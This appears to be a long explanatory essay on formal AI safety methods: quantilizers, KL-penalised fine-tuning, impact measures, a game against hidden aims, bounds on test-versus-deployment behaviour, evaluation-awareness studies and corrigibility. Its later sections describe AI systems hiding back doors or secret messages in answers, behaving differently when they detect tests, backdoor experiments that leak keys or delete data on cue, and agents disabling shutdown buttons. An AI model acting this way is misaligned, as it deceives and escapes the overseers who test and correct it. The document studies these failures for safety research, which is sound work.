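Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, called such a system a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the problem she had in mind. An AI system told to win money on the stock market has no reason to care whether it causes a crash, and a search for the most profitable plan may well find one that does. A quantilizer searches less hard:

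1. Start with a baseline P, which gives the probability of each action that a trusted person might take.
2. Rank the actions by a utility function U, the designers' imperfect measure of success.
3. Keep the best actions, up to a total baseline probability of q.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its baseline probability.

At q = 0.01, the system picks from the top 1% of what people would do. The actions it keeps have a total baseline probability of q, so it has to divide their probabilities by q to make them add up to one. It never takes the others. If Q(E) is the probability of an event E under the quantilizer, then for every E

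Q(E) ≤ P(E)/q.

This is a ratio bound with k = 1/q. It has the same form as the inequality in differential privacy and near access-freeness, but like the copyright version it limits only increases. For any cost c that is never negative, the argument that limited changes in expected utility under differential privacy then gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_P[c]/q.

The designers don't need to know what c is to limit the damage. If trusted traders do an average of $1 of unnoticed damage per trade, the quantilizer does an average of at most $100 per trade, whether the damage is a crash or something the designers never thought of.

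But success is an event too, so the same factor limits it:

| At q = 0.01 | Probability under the baseline | Highest probability under the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | One in a million | One in 10,000 |
| Success | 0.2% | 20% |

The quantilizer reaches the full 20% if U ranks every successful action above all the others, because these actions then make up a fifth of the top 1%.

In the worst case, the quantilizer saves time but does not reduce risk. Suppose a failed attempt can be repeated. A trusted person would need 500 attempts on average to succeed, with a total risk of catastrophe of about one in 2,000. The quantilizer would need five attempts, each with a risk of up to one in 10,000, so its total risk could also reach one in 2,000. If catastrophes are no more common among highly ranked actions than elsewhere, its total risk is only about five in a million.

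The bound can also guarantee that the system helps some of the time. If trusted people fail at a task only 0.1% of the time, the quantilizer fails at most 10% of the time, however badly the designers chose U. If trusted people do nothing in fewer than 1% of cases, a system that always did nothing would break the bound. So whether this property is negative or positive depends on the baseline, much as it depends on the default action for harmlessness.

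In a research agenda written with colleagues, Taylor (2016) justifies the method by imagining an adversary who picks the worst possible hidden cost function that still keeps the baseline's average cost low. If that average can be at most $1, the adversary can put a cost of $10,000 on a single action that people take once in 10,000 cases. A system that always takes this action because it ranks highest incurs the full $10,000 each time. The quantilizer takes it at most once in 100 cases, so its average cost is at most $100. Taylor proved that no other method with an equally good guarantee achieves a higher expected U.

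### Hidden benefits and repeated choices

The proof assumes that the hidden effects of an action are never good. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* drops this assumption. Suppose half of a charity's usual projects have an unmeasured benefit of $1 million and the other half do unmeasured damage of $1 million. The hidden effects average zero under the baseline, but the top 1% of projects by the charity's own measure might all be damaging. Carey finds that if hidden benefits and losses can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of the baseline has any guarantee, which is also what the proof about opposite preferences concluded.

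A limit on how often the measure of success is wrong gives a more useful result. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents whose reward signal is faulty in some situations. Suppose a robot's sensors report rewards between 0 and 1, and an adversary can corrupt them in at most five places. A robot that heads for the highest reading may end up at a corrupted sensor and get no true reward. If it picks at random among 100 places with readings of at least 0.8, at least 95 of those readings are genuine, so its true reward averages at least 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. This guarantees success even against an adversary, but someone has to know that there are at most five faults.

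Repetition weakens the bound, as it did for copyright. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system makes ten choices and picks from the top 10% each time, a sequence of choices can become up to 10^10 times as likely as under the baseline, so one with a baseline probability of one in ten billion could become certain. Picking once from the top 10% of whole plans prevents this. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows how to do this when the hidden harm builds up step by step, and gives an efficient method for finding the best plan.

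However, a single factor of 100 helps little in a long task. Suppose a project needs 20 good decisions in a row, and people get each one right half the time. They succeed about once in a million attempts, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 succeeds at most about once in 10,000.

### The penalty used to train language models

Developers of language models already use a softer version of this idea. After a model has learned to imitate text, they train it further to produce answers that people prefer. A second model, the reward model, predicts people's ratings, and the language model may learn to exploit its mistakes. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from an earlier version, the reference model. Training maximises the average of

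r(y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where r(y) is the predicted rating of answer y, π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between a model's probabilities and the reference model's, measured in nats. A limit on KL allows a huge ratio for one answer if the others stay close to the reference, while a ratio bound limits the ratio for every answer.

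The difference is large in practice. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its baseline. Suppose developers accept any system within 4.6 nats. The system could then raise a one-in-a-million catastrophe to 38% and otherwise behave as before, because

0.38 × ln(0.38/0.000001) + 0.62 × ln(0.62/0.999999) ≈ 4.6.

The ratio bound allowed one in 10,000.

A penalty on divergence from the reference model doesn't fix in advance how large the divergence will be. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximises the objective. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales, where r(y) is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference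 model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. At β = 0.1, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 22,000 times more likely relative to its rivals. Unless rewards have a known maximum, this ratio has no upper limit.

Training methods differ in whether and how they hold a model close to a reference. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training method for models that reason at length, drops the penalty because such models are supposed to move far from where they started. It rewards answers that a program can check, so there is no reward model to exploit. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model in training. Even if a strict bound let probabilities no more than double relative to each new reference, ten replacements would allow a 1,024-fold increase in total. *Reinforcement Learning from Human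 Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the reference as a model whose style developers want to stay close to, which is a much weaker reason for choosing a baseline than evidence that it is safe.

### When the baseline is an imitation

Developers might choose careful people as the baseline, but they have no formula for what careful people do, so they have to train a model to imitate them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed that staying close to the imitator may not keep a system close to the people. (The lead researcher is Michael Cohen, not the Aloni Cohen who worked on copyright.)

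Suppose trusted people never press a certain button, and the imitator gives pressing it a 1% chance because its examples didn't rule that out. The imitator scores very well by the usual measure, the people's divergence from it, which is only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A new system that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes presses the button and they never do. A ratio bound doesn't help either, because a quantilizer with q = 0.01, built on this imitator, could press the button every time.

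More training data might seem to solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows why it may not, even for an ideal imitator that considers every theory of human behaviour a computer could express and gives simpler theories more weight:

1. Take any theory of how the people behave. Choose an event that has never happened, and a goal U.
2. A second theory agrees with the first until the event happens, and then predicts that people will pursue U as effectively as possible.
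3. Both theories fit all past data equally well, so the data can't separate them. The second is less likely only because it takes longer to describe. If it needs Δ extra bits, it keeps at least 2^−Δ of the first theory's weight.
4. Once the event happens, a system can therefore switch to pursuing U at a one-off cost of about Δ bits of divergence. It pays almost nothing more, however long it continues.

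If Δ were 20, for example, the one-off amount would be about 14 nats. Δ depends mainly on how simple the goal and the event are, not on how cautious the people were. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that their number falls extraordinarily slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous data sets.

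No one can run this ideal imitator, so the experiment used a real model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and another played a teacher and was trained further with a reward that depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. The teacher had a fixed divergence budget, instead of a penalty, of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments).

The trained teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Staying silent used little of the teacher's budget, so it used most of the budget early, to switch to silence. With the same total budget, longer conversations contained at least as large a share of silent turns. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat version 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat version 88.7% of the time.

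Cohen and colleagues note that e^10 is about 22,000, and doubt that even one in 22,000 real lessons has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student's remarks with silence. They infer that the imitator made silence too likely. That is a guess, because nobody counted the lessons. The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because it had learned too little. They say it supports parts of the argument but does not confirm the theorem, because Mixtral and the training were too weak to produce the full effect.

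One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible theory assigns it. If three theories give an action 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true description of the people is among the plausible theories, the imitator is never more likely than the people to take an action, so any limit on an AI's divergence from the imitator also holds for its divergence from the people.

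The pessimistic imitator avoids the flaw in the data-splitting method for copyright because it never scales its probabilities back up to sum to one. The drawback is that people have to remain available to help, though requests become rare in the long run. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for a large model.

A LessWrong reply in the discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests checking that a system's output looks normal at several scales, from single words to a summary of the whole conversation. Endless silence would look odd in a summary even if each silent turn carried only a small penalty. The reply did not include a test of this idea. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* is pessimistic about quantilizing a learned model at all, because the formal guarantee relative to normal human behaviour disappears and finding an answer in the top 1% takes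 about 100 samples. It predicts that developers will therefore get more from a larger model.

### Doing nothing as the baseline

Impact measures use another baseline, the world as it would be if the AI system did nothing. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the hope that these measures will give an AI system a reason not to change the world drastically in pursuit of its goals.

Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises a system for making situations unreachable. Suppose a robot has to move a box past a vase. The box can be on the left or the right, and the vase whole or broken, which makes four situations. If the robot does nothing, it can still reach all four. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach two of the four, so the penalty is 0.5. Carrying the box around the vase incurs no penalty, because the robot can carry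 it back.

Attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, instead uses a set of auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary. It compares how well the system could pursue each goal after an action with how well it could after waiting, and penalises any difference. A system that could achieve 50% of each goal after waiting and 90% after taking over a factory gets a penalty of 0.4, even though nothing has become harder for it. This is meant to discourage systems from acquiring power. Like differential privacy, the rule limits changes in both directions.

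Neither measure depends on what people want, which can lead to strange results. Taylor's research agenda describes a system that has to build a house with as little impact as possible, as measured by an earlier proposal. Living in the house would change the owner's life and the local economy, so the system could lower its impact by building the house and keeping the owner out. The agenda suggests exempting effects that follow from achieving the goal. But if the house later collapsed because of a bad design, that would also follow from achieving the goal, so the exemption would cover it.

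Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that any impact measure can meet three demands at once:

- It is objective, meaning that it doesn't depend on human values.
- It is safe, meaning that it rules out every catastrophic plan.
- It is useful, meaning that the system can still do worthwhile things.

Any two of the three are easy to combine. For example, a penalty so large that the system never acts is objective and safe. To show why all three conflict, Shah imagines a world where people value human superiority at games very highly. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, would be a catastrophe there. A measure that ignores values would treat AlphaGo the same way in both worlds, so it can't allow AlphaGo in ours and forbid it in the imagined one.

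Shah presented this as a belief, not a proof. Turner replied that researchers often mistake "I don't see how" for "it can't be done", and that nobody had found a goal that a system using his method couldn't pursue in some low-impact way. He also argued that a system that expects people to switch it off if they disapprove will partly account for their values without having to learn them. Shah answered that a measure that relies on approval is no longer objective. Turner later said that Shah's three demands were about right.

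Krakovna largely agrees with Shah. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, she said that a measure which is both useful and independent of values is probably impossible. Some participants in the debate have settled for a measure that needs some information about preferences, but not a full account of them. This seems more promising, because people who disagree about most things may still agree that poisoning a river is a large impact. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* suggests another use for value-neutrality. If developers could split a system into a part that contains its goals and a part that pursues goals of any kind equally well, they would only have to inspect the first part for bad values.

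Quantilizers get their information about values from the baseline, so they don't escape Shah's objection, even though their bound mentions no values, limits every catastrophe and allows up to 100 times as much success. Careful people care about avoiding catastrophes, so their behaviour rarely causes them. Inaction carries no information about values, so an impact measure has to get it from somewhere else.

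### Who certifies the baseline?

Taylor's agenda calls the choice of baseline the main problem with quantilizers. A random choice from the baseline has to be safe, and a random choice from its top 1% has to be good enough to solve the task.

Ordinary human behaviour may not be a trustworthy baseline. Suppose one business plan in 200 involves fraud, and fraud pays best. A quantilizer that ranks plans by profit and picks at random from the top 1% will choose fraud half the time. This is within its guarantee, which allows fraud to be up to 100 times as likely as in the baseline, but that guarantee gives little protection against harms that people cause fairly often. Restricting the baseline to honest businesspeople would help, but someone would have to decide who counts as honest.

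To be 95% confident that a baseline causes a catastrophe less than once in a million cases, an auditor needs records of about three million cases without one. Testing the finished system directly takes only about 30,000 catastrophe-free cases to show a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence. But records of the baseline may already exist, and the bound they give holds for every U, so the auditor doesn't have to repeat the work when the designers change the system's goal.

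The records also have to describe the conditions in which the system will work. People who behave well with ordinary powers might behave differently if they could act a thousand times faster or control a power grid.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that designers may be tempted to keep lowering q because this seems to improve performance, even as it adds risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails. The paper also says that a quantilizer has no special reason to build other quantilizers when it creates new systems. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will seldom hand its work to a system that maximises U if doing so would be bizarre under the baseline. That protection depends on how often the people in the baseline build such systems themselves.

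A quantilizer is unlikely to be both useful and safe on tasks that no trusted person has ever done. Suppose people working in their usual way would find a cure for some disease once in a trillion attempts. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer could raise that chance only to one in ten billion. Raising it to 20% requires a factor of 200 billion, at which a one-in-a-million catastrophe could become certain. People can sometimes divide such a task into steps that a trusted person could do, and use a separate quantilizer for each. But the factors for the steps multiply, so someone has to show that no combination of acceptable steps causes a catastrophe.

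## Can hidden aims, test-dependent behaviour and resistance to shutdown be ruled out without defining good values?

An AI system might pursue a hidden aim, behave well only during tests, or resist shutdown. Researchers can describe most of what avoiding these failures requires as rules about what must not influence what, without defining good values. But a system can follow the rules about hidden aims and tests and still behave badly in the open. Accepting shutdown also requires the system to respond to people, so someone has to decide whom it should obey.

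### Hidden aims among equally good answers

Most requests have many acceptable answers. Two different programs can do the same job, and two research plans can be equally sound. *Unexploitable search*, a May 2025 post by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers an AI system that uses this freedom for its own purposes. For example, the system might always choose a version of a program that leaves an opening for a later attack.

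The post's main example is a system that gives sound advice about experiments but never mentions what the researchers have overlooked. A commenter objected that this is a different problem, because reviewers who can recognise the oversight would score advice higher if it pointed this out. The harder case is an answer that does well on everything reviewers can check but has a flaw too subtle for them to notice.

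The post formalises the problem in two ways. Both require the system to score nearly as well as it can on a visible reward, such as whether the program works.

- **Secret reward:** the system also tries to maximise a second reward that nobody else knows about.
- **Hidden message:** the system uses its choice of answer, y, to send secret bits, z, that have nothing to do with the request. The quantity to limit is the channel capacity from z to y, which is the amount of information about z that the answers can carry.

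If a request has 1,024 equally good answers, the choice among them can carry 10 bits, because 2^10 = 1,024. A hundred such requests can carry 1,000 bits. If the system picks at random, its answers carry no information about z.

The hidden-message version doesn't mention any goal. It is similar in form to encryption, with z as the message, and like secrecy it depends on comparing what the system would have done in different cases. The post argues that limiting hidden messages would also roughly limit secret rewards. If z encodes which aim the system has, and the answers don't depend on z, the system can't be adapting its answers to that aim.

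However, a system that puts the same back door into every program has a hidden aim but sends no message, because its choice never varies. A system that always returns a blank page also sends no message, so the visible reward has to be a separate requirement in the post.

### A game that rewards variety

The obvious remedy is to make the system choose at random among good answers, but the post expects the ideal version of this to be infeasible for most tasks. Some training methods reward randomness, but a system can become more random by varying the names in a program while keeping the back door.

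A standard trick in theoretical computer science converts each answer into k random-looking bits and accepts only answers whose bits are all zero. Finding one takes about 2^k attempts, or about a million for k = 20, but a long program may have thousands of bits of freedom.

The post instead proposes a game between two AI players:

1. Bob sees the request and secretly chooses a rule that labels some answers "evil".
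2. Alice, the system in training, writes an answer without seeing the rule.
3. Alice wins if the rule doesn't label her answer evil.
4. If it does, Bob wins if he can produce an answer with a similar score that his rule accepts.

Bob's rule can be unrelated to real evil. Suppose a request has four equally good answers. Bob does best with a rule that accepts only one of them, which he can then produce himself. If Alice always writes answer A, Bob accepts only B and always wins. If she writes A 40% of the time and each of the others 20%, Bob accepts only B, and she wins 20% of the time. If she chooses among the four with equal probability, she wins 25% of the time whichever one Bob accepts. When both choose this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the game is in equilibrium.

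To draw a conclusion about safety, the post assumes that near every bad answer there is a good one with a similar visible reward. For example, a program with a back door has a counterpart without one. The post concludes that at least half of Alice's answers will be good, but this follows only if each bad answer has its own good counterpart. If one clean program has nine variants with different back doors, each variant has a good neighbour, but a random choice among the ten is bad 90% of the time. The post says that a finer analysis would have to define "near".

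With unlimited computing power, the game only reproduces the random choice it was meant to replace. It may do better if Bob is limited to rules that he can state in a short prompt. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice gains nothing by varying the names. The guarantee then depends on short prompts being able to pick out every kind of dangerous answer, and on Alice and Bob not colluding in pursuit of a shared aim.

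The commenter also objected that the game could make a good system worse. If short prompts can describe evil answers, Bob can reverse those prompts so that they label harmless answers evil. A system that would otherwise have been harmless then has to write bad answers about half the time to avoid being predictable. The commenter saw no way to reduce that rate from one half to almost zero.

The authors replied that nearly all high-scoring answers are probably harmless, so a system that is always harmless is close to choosing at random, while one that is always evil is far from it. The commenter answered that this argument relies on a random choice among all answers, which the short prompts were supposed to make unnecessary.

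The authors then separated three goals. The first is to stop Alice from always giving the same kind of answer, and the second is to stop her from consistently serving any one hidden aim. The game might achieve both. Suppose a plot needs matching flaws in ten programs, and the game keeps each aim's share of Alice's choices below 10%. If she chooses independently each time, the chance that all ten flaws serve a given plot is less than one in ten billion. The third goal, making every kind of harmful answer rare, requires a much stronger assumption, which the authors doubt holds for back doors in code.

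The game is therefore better suited to countering plots that need many coordinated answers than a single disastrous answer. The post is explicitly about tasks in which no single failure is catastrophic. The commenter preferred penalising divergence from what a person would write, an approach that requires a trusted baseline. The post doesn't test the game, but one author suggested training a model to write insecure code and checking whether the game returns the rate of security flaws to normal.

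### Behaving the same in tests and in use

Even a system with no hidden message could behave differently when it detects a test. Developers and regulators rely on tests to decide whether a system is safe to release, so they want it to behave the same way whether or not it is being tested.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, gives a bound on how much the behaviour can differ. Let R be the setting, which is equally likely to be a test or real use. Let Z be everything the system sees, and let each action have a loss between 0 and B. Then

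|average loss in tests − average loss in use| ≤ B · √(2 · I(Z; R)),

where I(Z; R) is the mutual information between Z and R, measured in nats. It is zero if nothing the system sees gives the setting away. The proof has three steps:

1. The average losses can differ by at most B times the largest difference, between the two settings, in the probability of any set of actions.
2. By a standard inequality, that difference is at most √(2 · I(A; R)), where A is the system's action.
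3. The setting can affect the action only through what the system sees, so I(A; R) is at most I(Z; R).

If the system's only clue to the setting is right 55% of the time, the clue carries about 0.005 nats of information, and the losses can differ by at most 10% of B. If the clue is right 80% of the time, the limit is 62% of B. Beyond about 95% accuracy, the bound no longer rules anything out.

The proof works only if the same action has the same loss in both settings. Santos-Grueiro's definition allows the loss to depend on the setting, and when it does, the bound can fail. For example, a system that behaves identically in both settings could send an email that harms nobody in a sealed test but does damage in real use.

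A system that leaks customers' data in 30% of tests and 30% of real conversations satisfies the requirement, because it misbehaves equally often in both. The requirement makes tests informative about real conversations, even though it doesn't make the system good. If the rates can differ by at most five percentage points and the system leaks data in 1% of tests, it leaks data in at most 6% of comparable real conversations.

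A limit on differences in behaviour applies to every kind of misconduct at once, much as differential privacy covers every utility function. Testers who later discover a new concern can check their old records for it. They need to judge what counts as misconduct to interpret the results, but not to define the requirement.

### Training a system to ignore the setting

Santos-Grueiro also tried to train models to ignore such clues. A small neural network, called a probe, predicts the setting from the model's internal state just before the model answers. Training rewards the model for doing its task and for making the probe fail, and a number α sets the weight of the second reward.

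The experiments used two open models, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each run lasted 80 training steps, during which α rose gradually from zero. There were three kinds of misbehaviour, each tied to a cue:

- saying that the Earth is flat if the user's profile says "Flat Earther";
- adding a command that deletes data to a database query if the year is 2026 instead of 2025;
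- revealing a secret key if the request carries a debugging tag.

| Misbehaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Flat Earth | Stopped at α ≈ 1.0 | Stopped near 0.375, then returned |
| Deleting data | Never stopped | Stopped at about 0.56–0.75, then returned |
| Revealing the key | Stopped at about 0.83 | Stopped at about 0.44–0.63, returned, then stopped again |

More pressure therefore didn't reliably improve behaviour, and making the probe fail wasn't enough to improve it either. In the flat-Earth case, the probe did little better than guessing by α ≈ 0.5, but Qwen kept giving the false answer until α was about 1.0. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method can make such behaviour harder to maintain but can't guarantee its removal.

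These experiments are weak evidence about real tests. They used profiles, years and tags to represent the difference between testing and use, and measured each kind of misbehaviour with one fixed prompt. None of the training examples listed for the third case contains the secret key, so it is unclear how the models learned to reveal it. Santos-Grueiro planned runs with α held constant, to check that gradually increasing it hadn't caused the effects, but the results tables cover only the runs in which α increased.

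A failed probe shows only that one small network couldn't find the information, whereas secure encryption has to withstand every feasible attacker. The rest of the model might still use information that the probe missed.

### How well models recognise tests

Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it looked like part of a benchmark. They measured success by the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition.

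The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in the study from each company scored higher than that company's older ones. A score of 0.89 implies that, at some cut-off, the percentage of tests the model flags as tests is at least 53 points higher than the percentage of real conversations it flags. A bound based on how well such a model can tell whether it is being tested would therefore have to allow a large gap between its behaviour in tests and in real conversations.

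But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, or act on it. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on recognition, assuming the models answer honestly. They also found that differences between the models that wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like those transcripts seemed. Some of the apparent recognition may therefore depend on writing style.

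Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal states of six open models. In every model, a simple calculation on the internal state separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts did not mention that the prompt might be a test, and the internal measure barely predicted which responses would. Reading a model's responses is therefore a poor way to find out whether it has recognised a test.

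Developers report similar results for newer models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the rates of test awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that the model showed internal signs of awareness without mentioning it in the text in 6.5% of turns in test conversations. It mentioned being tested in 1.1% of turns.

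Test awareness appears to have had only a modest effect on behaviour so far, at least in Anthropic's models. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing internal signs of test awareness made that model somewhat more likely to cooperate with harmful instructions. This might mean the model behaves worse when it thinks a conversation is real. But Anthropic also suggests that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be equally cautious with real users. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that test awareness and reasoning about grades appeared to have only modest effects on behaviour.

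### Why shutdown is difficult to specify

If tests miss a problem, people may have to switch a system off after its release. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI asked how to design an agent that would accept this. They made five demands, which Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates roughly as follows:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.
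2. It doesn't prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
4. Any agents it creates also accept shutdown.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

These demands conflict with simple goals. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being off at 0, and there is a 20% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. Leaving the button alone is worth 8 on average, while disabling it is worth 10. If the designers reward shutdown with 12 instead of 0, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button.

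A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives. Stuart Armstrong proposed this idea, known as utility indifference, in 2010. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into its successors. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered fail the fourth demand, and they left the problem open.

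Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied a narrower problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more valuable job of carrying in boxes from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it in. If carrying is worth 10, sorting is worth 6, and rain interrupts half the trips, the robot may learn that going outside is worth only 5 on average and stay inside even when it is dry.

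An agent is safely interruptible if it learns to behave as though interruptions would never happen. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some standard learning methods already have this property and that others need a small change. Safe interruptibility is purely a rule of non-influence, because it requires only that interruptions not affect what the agent learns to prefer. But Nayebi points out that such methods don't ensure honesty or make successors accept shutdown.

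### Ranking safety above the task

The small set of values that Nayebi recommends takes the form of five ranked objectives. The basic model is a game with one round. The assistant can disable the switch and act, propose an action and wait for approval, or turn itself off. Its total score is

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

where the weights α decrease from first to last and the objectives are

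- U₁, deference: +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or turning itself off;
- U₂, access to the switch: a penalty for changing the chance that the switch works;
- U₃, truthfulness: +1 if every statement is true and −1 otherwise;
- U₄, low impact: a penalty based on attainable utility preservation, for changing how well the assistant could pursue other goals;
- U₅, usefulness: the value of the task, between −B and B.

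The weights must be far enough apart that success on lower objectives can't compensate for a violation of a higher one. If B = 1 and the smallest penalty for an irreversible action is 0.5, the weights 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 are enough. An agent that acts without approval instead of waiting then loses 2 × 10 = 20 points and can gain at most 2 × 6 + 5 + 2 = 19 through truthfulness, low impact and the task.

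Nayebi proves that the best strategy in this game is always to wait, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects, and only then to be as useful as possible. This covers every demand except the one about successors, which doesn't arise in a single round. The highest-ranked objective rewards waiting directly, which makes the result less surprising. The theorem's main contribution is to show how large the weights must be.

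A second theorem allows for mistakes in learning the objectives and in planning. With the weights above, the probability of a violation is at most 3.2 × (4 × learning error + planning error). If both errors are 0.01, the limit is 3.2 × 0.05 = 16%.

### Why the guarantee weakens over time

Nayebi extends the guarantee to tasks with many rounds, in which new agents inherit the same objectives. This theorem uses a discount factor γ, which is the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. Each safety margin, meaning the amount by which a violation costs more than it could gain, has to exceed

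2 · γ/(1 − γ) · (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + B · α₅).

This condition can hold only if γ is below 0.1, because the margin for low impact is at most α₄ and the required spacing makes the sum in brackets more than 4.5 times α₄. A reward in the next round then counts for less than a tenth of the same reward now. Discounting this heavily may suit the four safety objectives, which score each step separately, but it would make the assistant poor at planning long tasks.

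The limit on the probability of a violation also contains the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1),

where T is the number of rounds. At γ = 0.1 and T = 10, this is about 1.1 billion. The limit grows in proportion to the errors, as Nayebi says, but it also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. For a task with ten rounds, the errors would have to be less than about a billionth of the safety margins for the theorem to guarantee anything.

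Outsiders might also alter the assistant's objectives. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible altered agent, whether it will ever break the rules. The proof resembles the one showing that no list of safe programs can be complete. Nayebi argues that checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Checks that sample an agent's behaviour can find only violations common enough to appear in the samples.

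Nayebi suggests ways to measure each objective in current language models, such as tests of factual accuracy for truthfulness. Extending the measures of truthfulness and impact from short chats to tasks that last for hours is still an open problem.

### Which demands require the system to act?

The five demands place different requirements on what may influence what:

| Demand | What it requires | Does a system that does nothing pass? |
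|---|---|---|
| Shut down when asked | The button affects the system | Yes, if stopping needs no further action |
| Don't prevent shutdown | The system doesn't stop people using the button | Yes |
| Don't cause shutdown | The system doesn't get the button pressed | Usually, though people may switch off a useless system |
| Create only agents that accept shutdown | The button affects any successors | Yes |
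| Otherwise pursue the goal | The goal affects the system | No |

Only the second and third are rules of non-influence. Shutdown itself requires the system to respond to the button, and sometimes the system must act before it can stop safely. An autopilot that receives the command in mid-air, for example, must first hand over control or land the plane.

A strict ban on influencing the button would also be too strong, because it would forbid a system from honestly reporting its own fault. Such a report makes people more likely to switch the system off, but they would want to have it. Nayebi's rules allow the report, because they protect the button's operation and require true statements. But the rules apply to each statement separately, so a system could still steer the decision by choosing which true statements to make. Ruling that out requires a distinction between informing people and manipulating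 them.

Accepting shutdown doesn't guarantee good results either. Nayebi proves that an assistant can meet the demands and still do harm on balance, as might happen if a careless supervisor approves a harmful plan, and that it can break them and do good. To show that the ranked objectives benefit people, Nayebi has to assume that the supervisor stops the assistant whenever going ahead would be worse on average than stopping, and that being off does no harm on average. The supervisor therefore supplies the value judgements that the assistant's design leaves out.

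These definitions also assume that someone has already decided who the supervisor is, as encryption does with its key holders, so an assistant that obeys a thief who stole the shutdown button can still meet all five demands.
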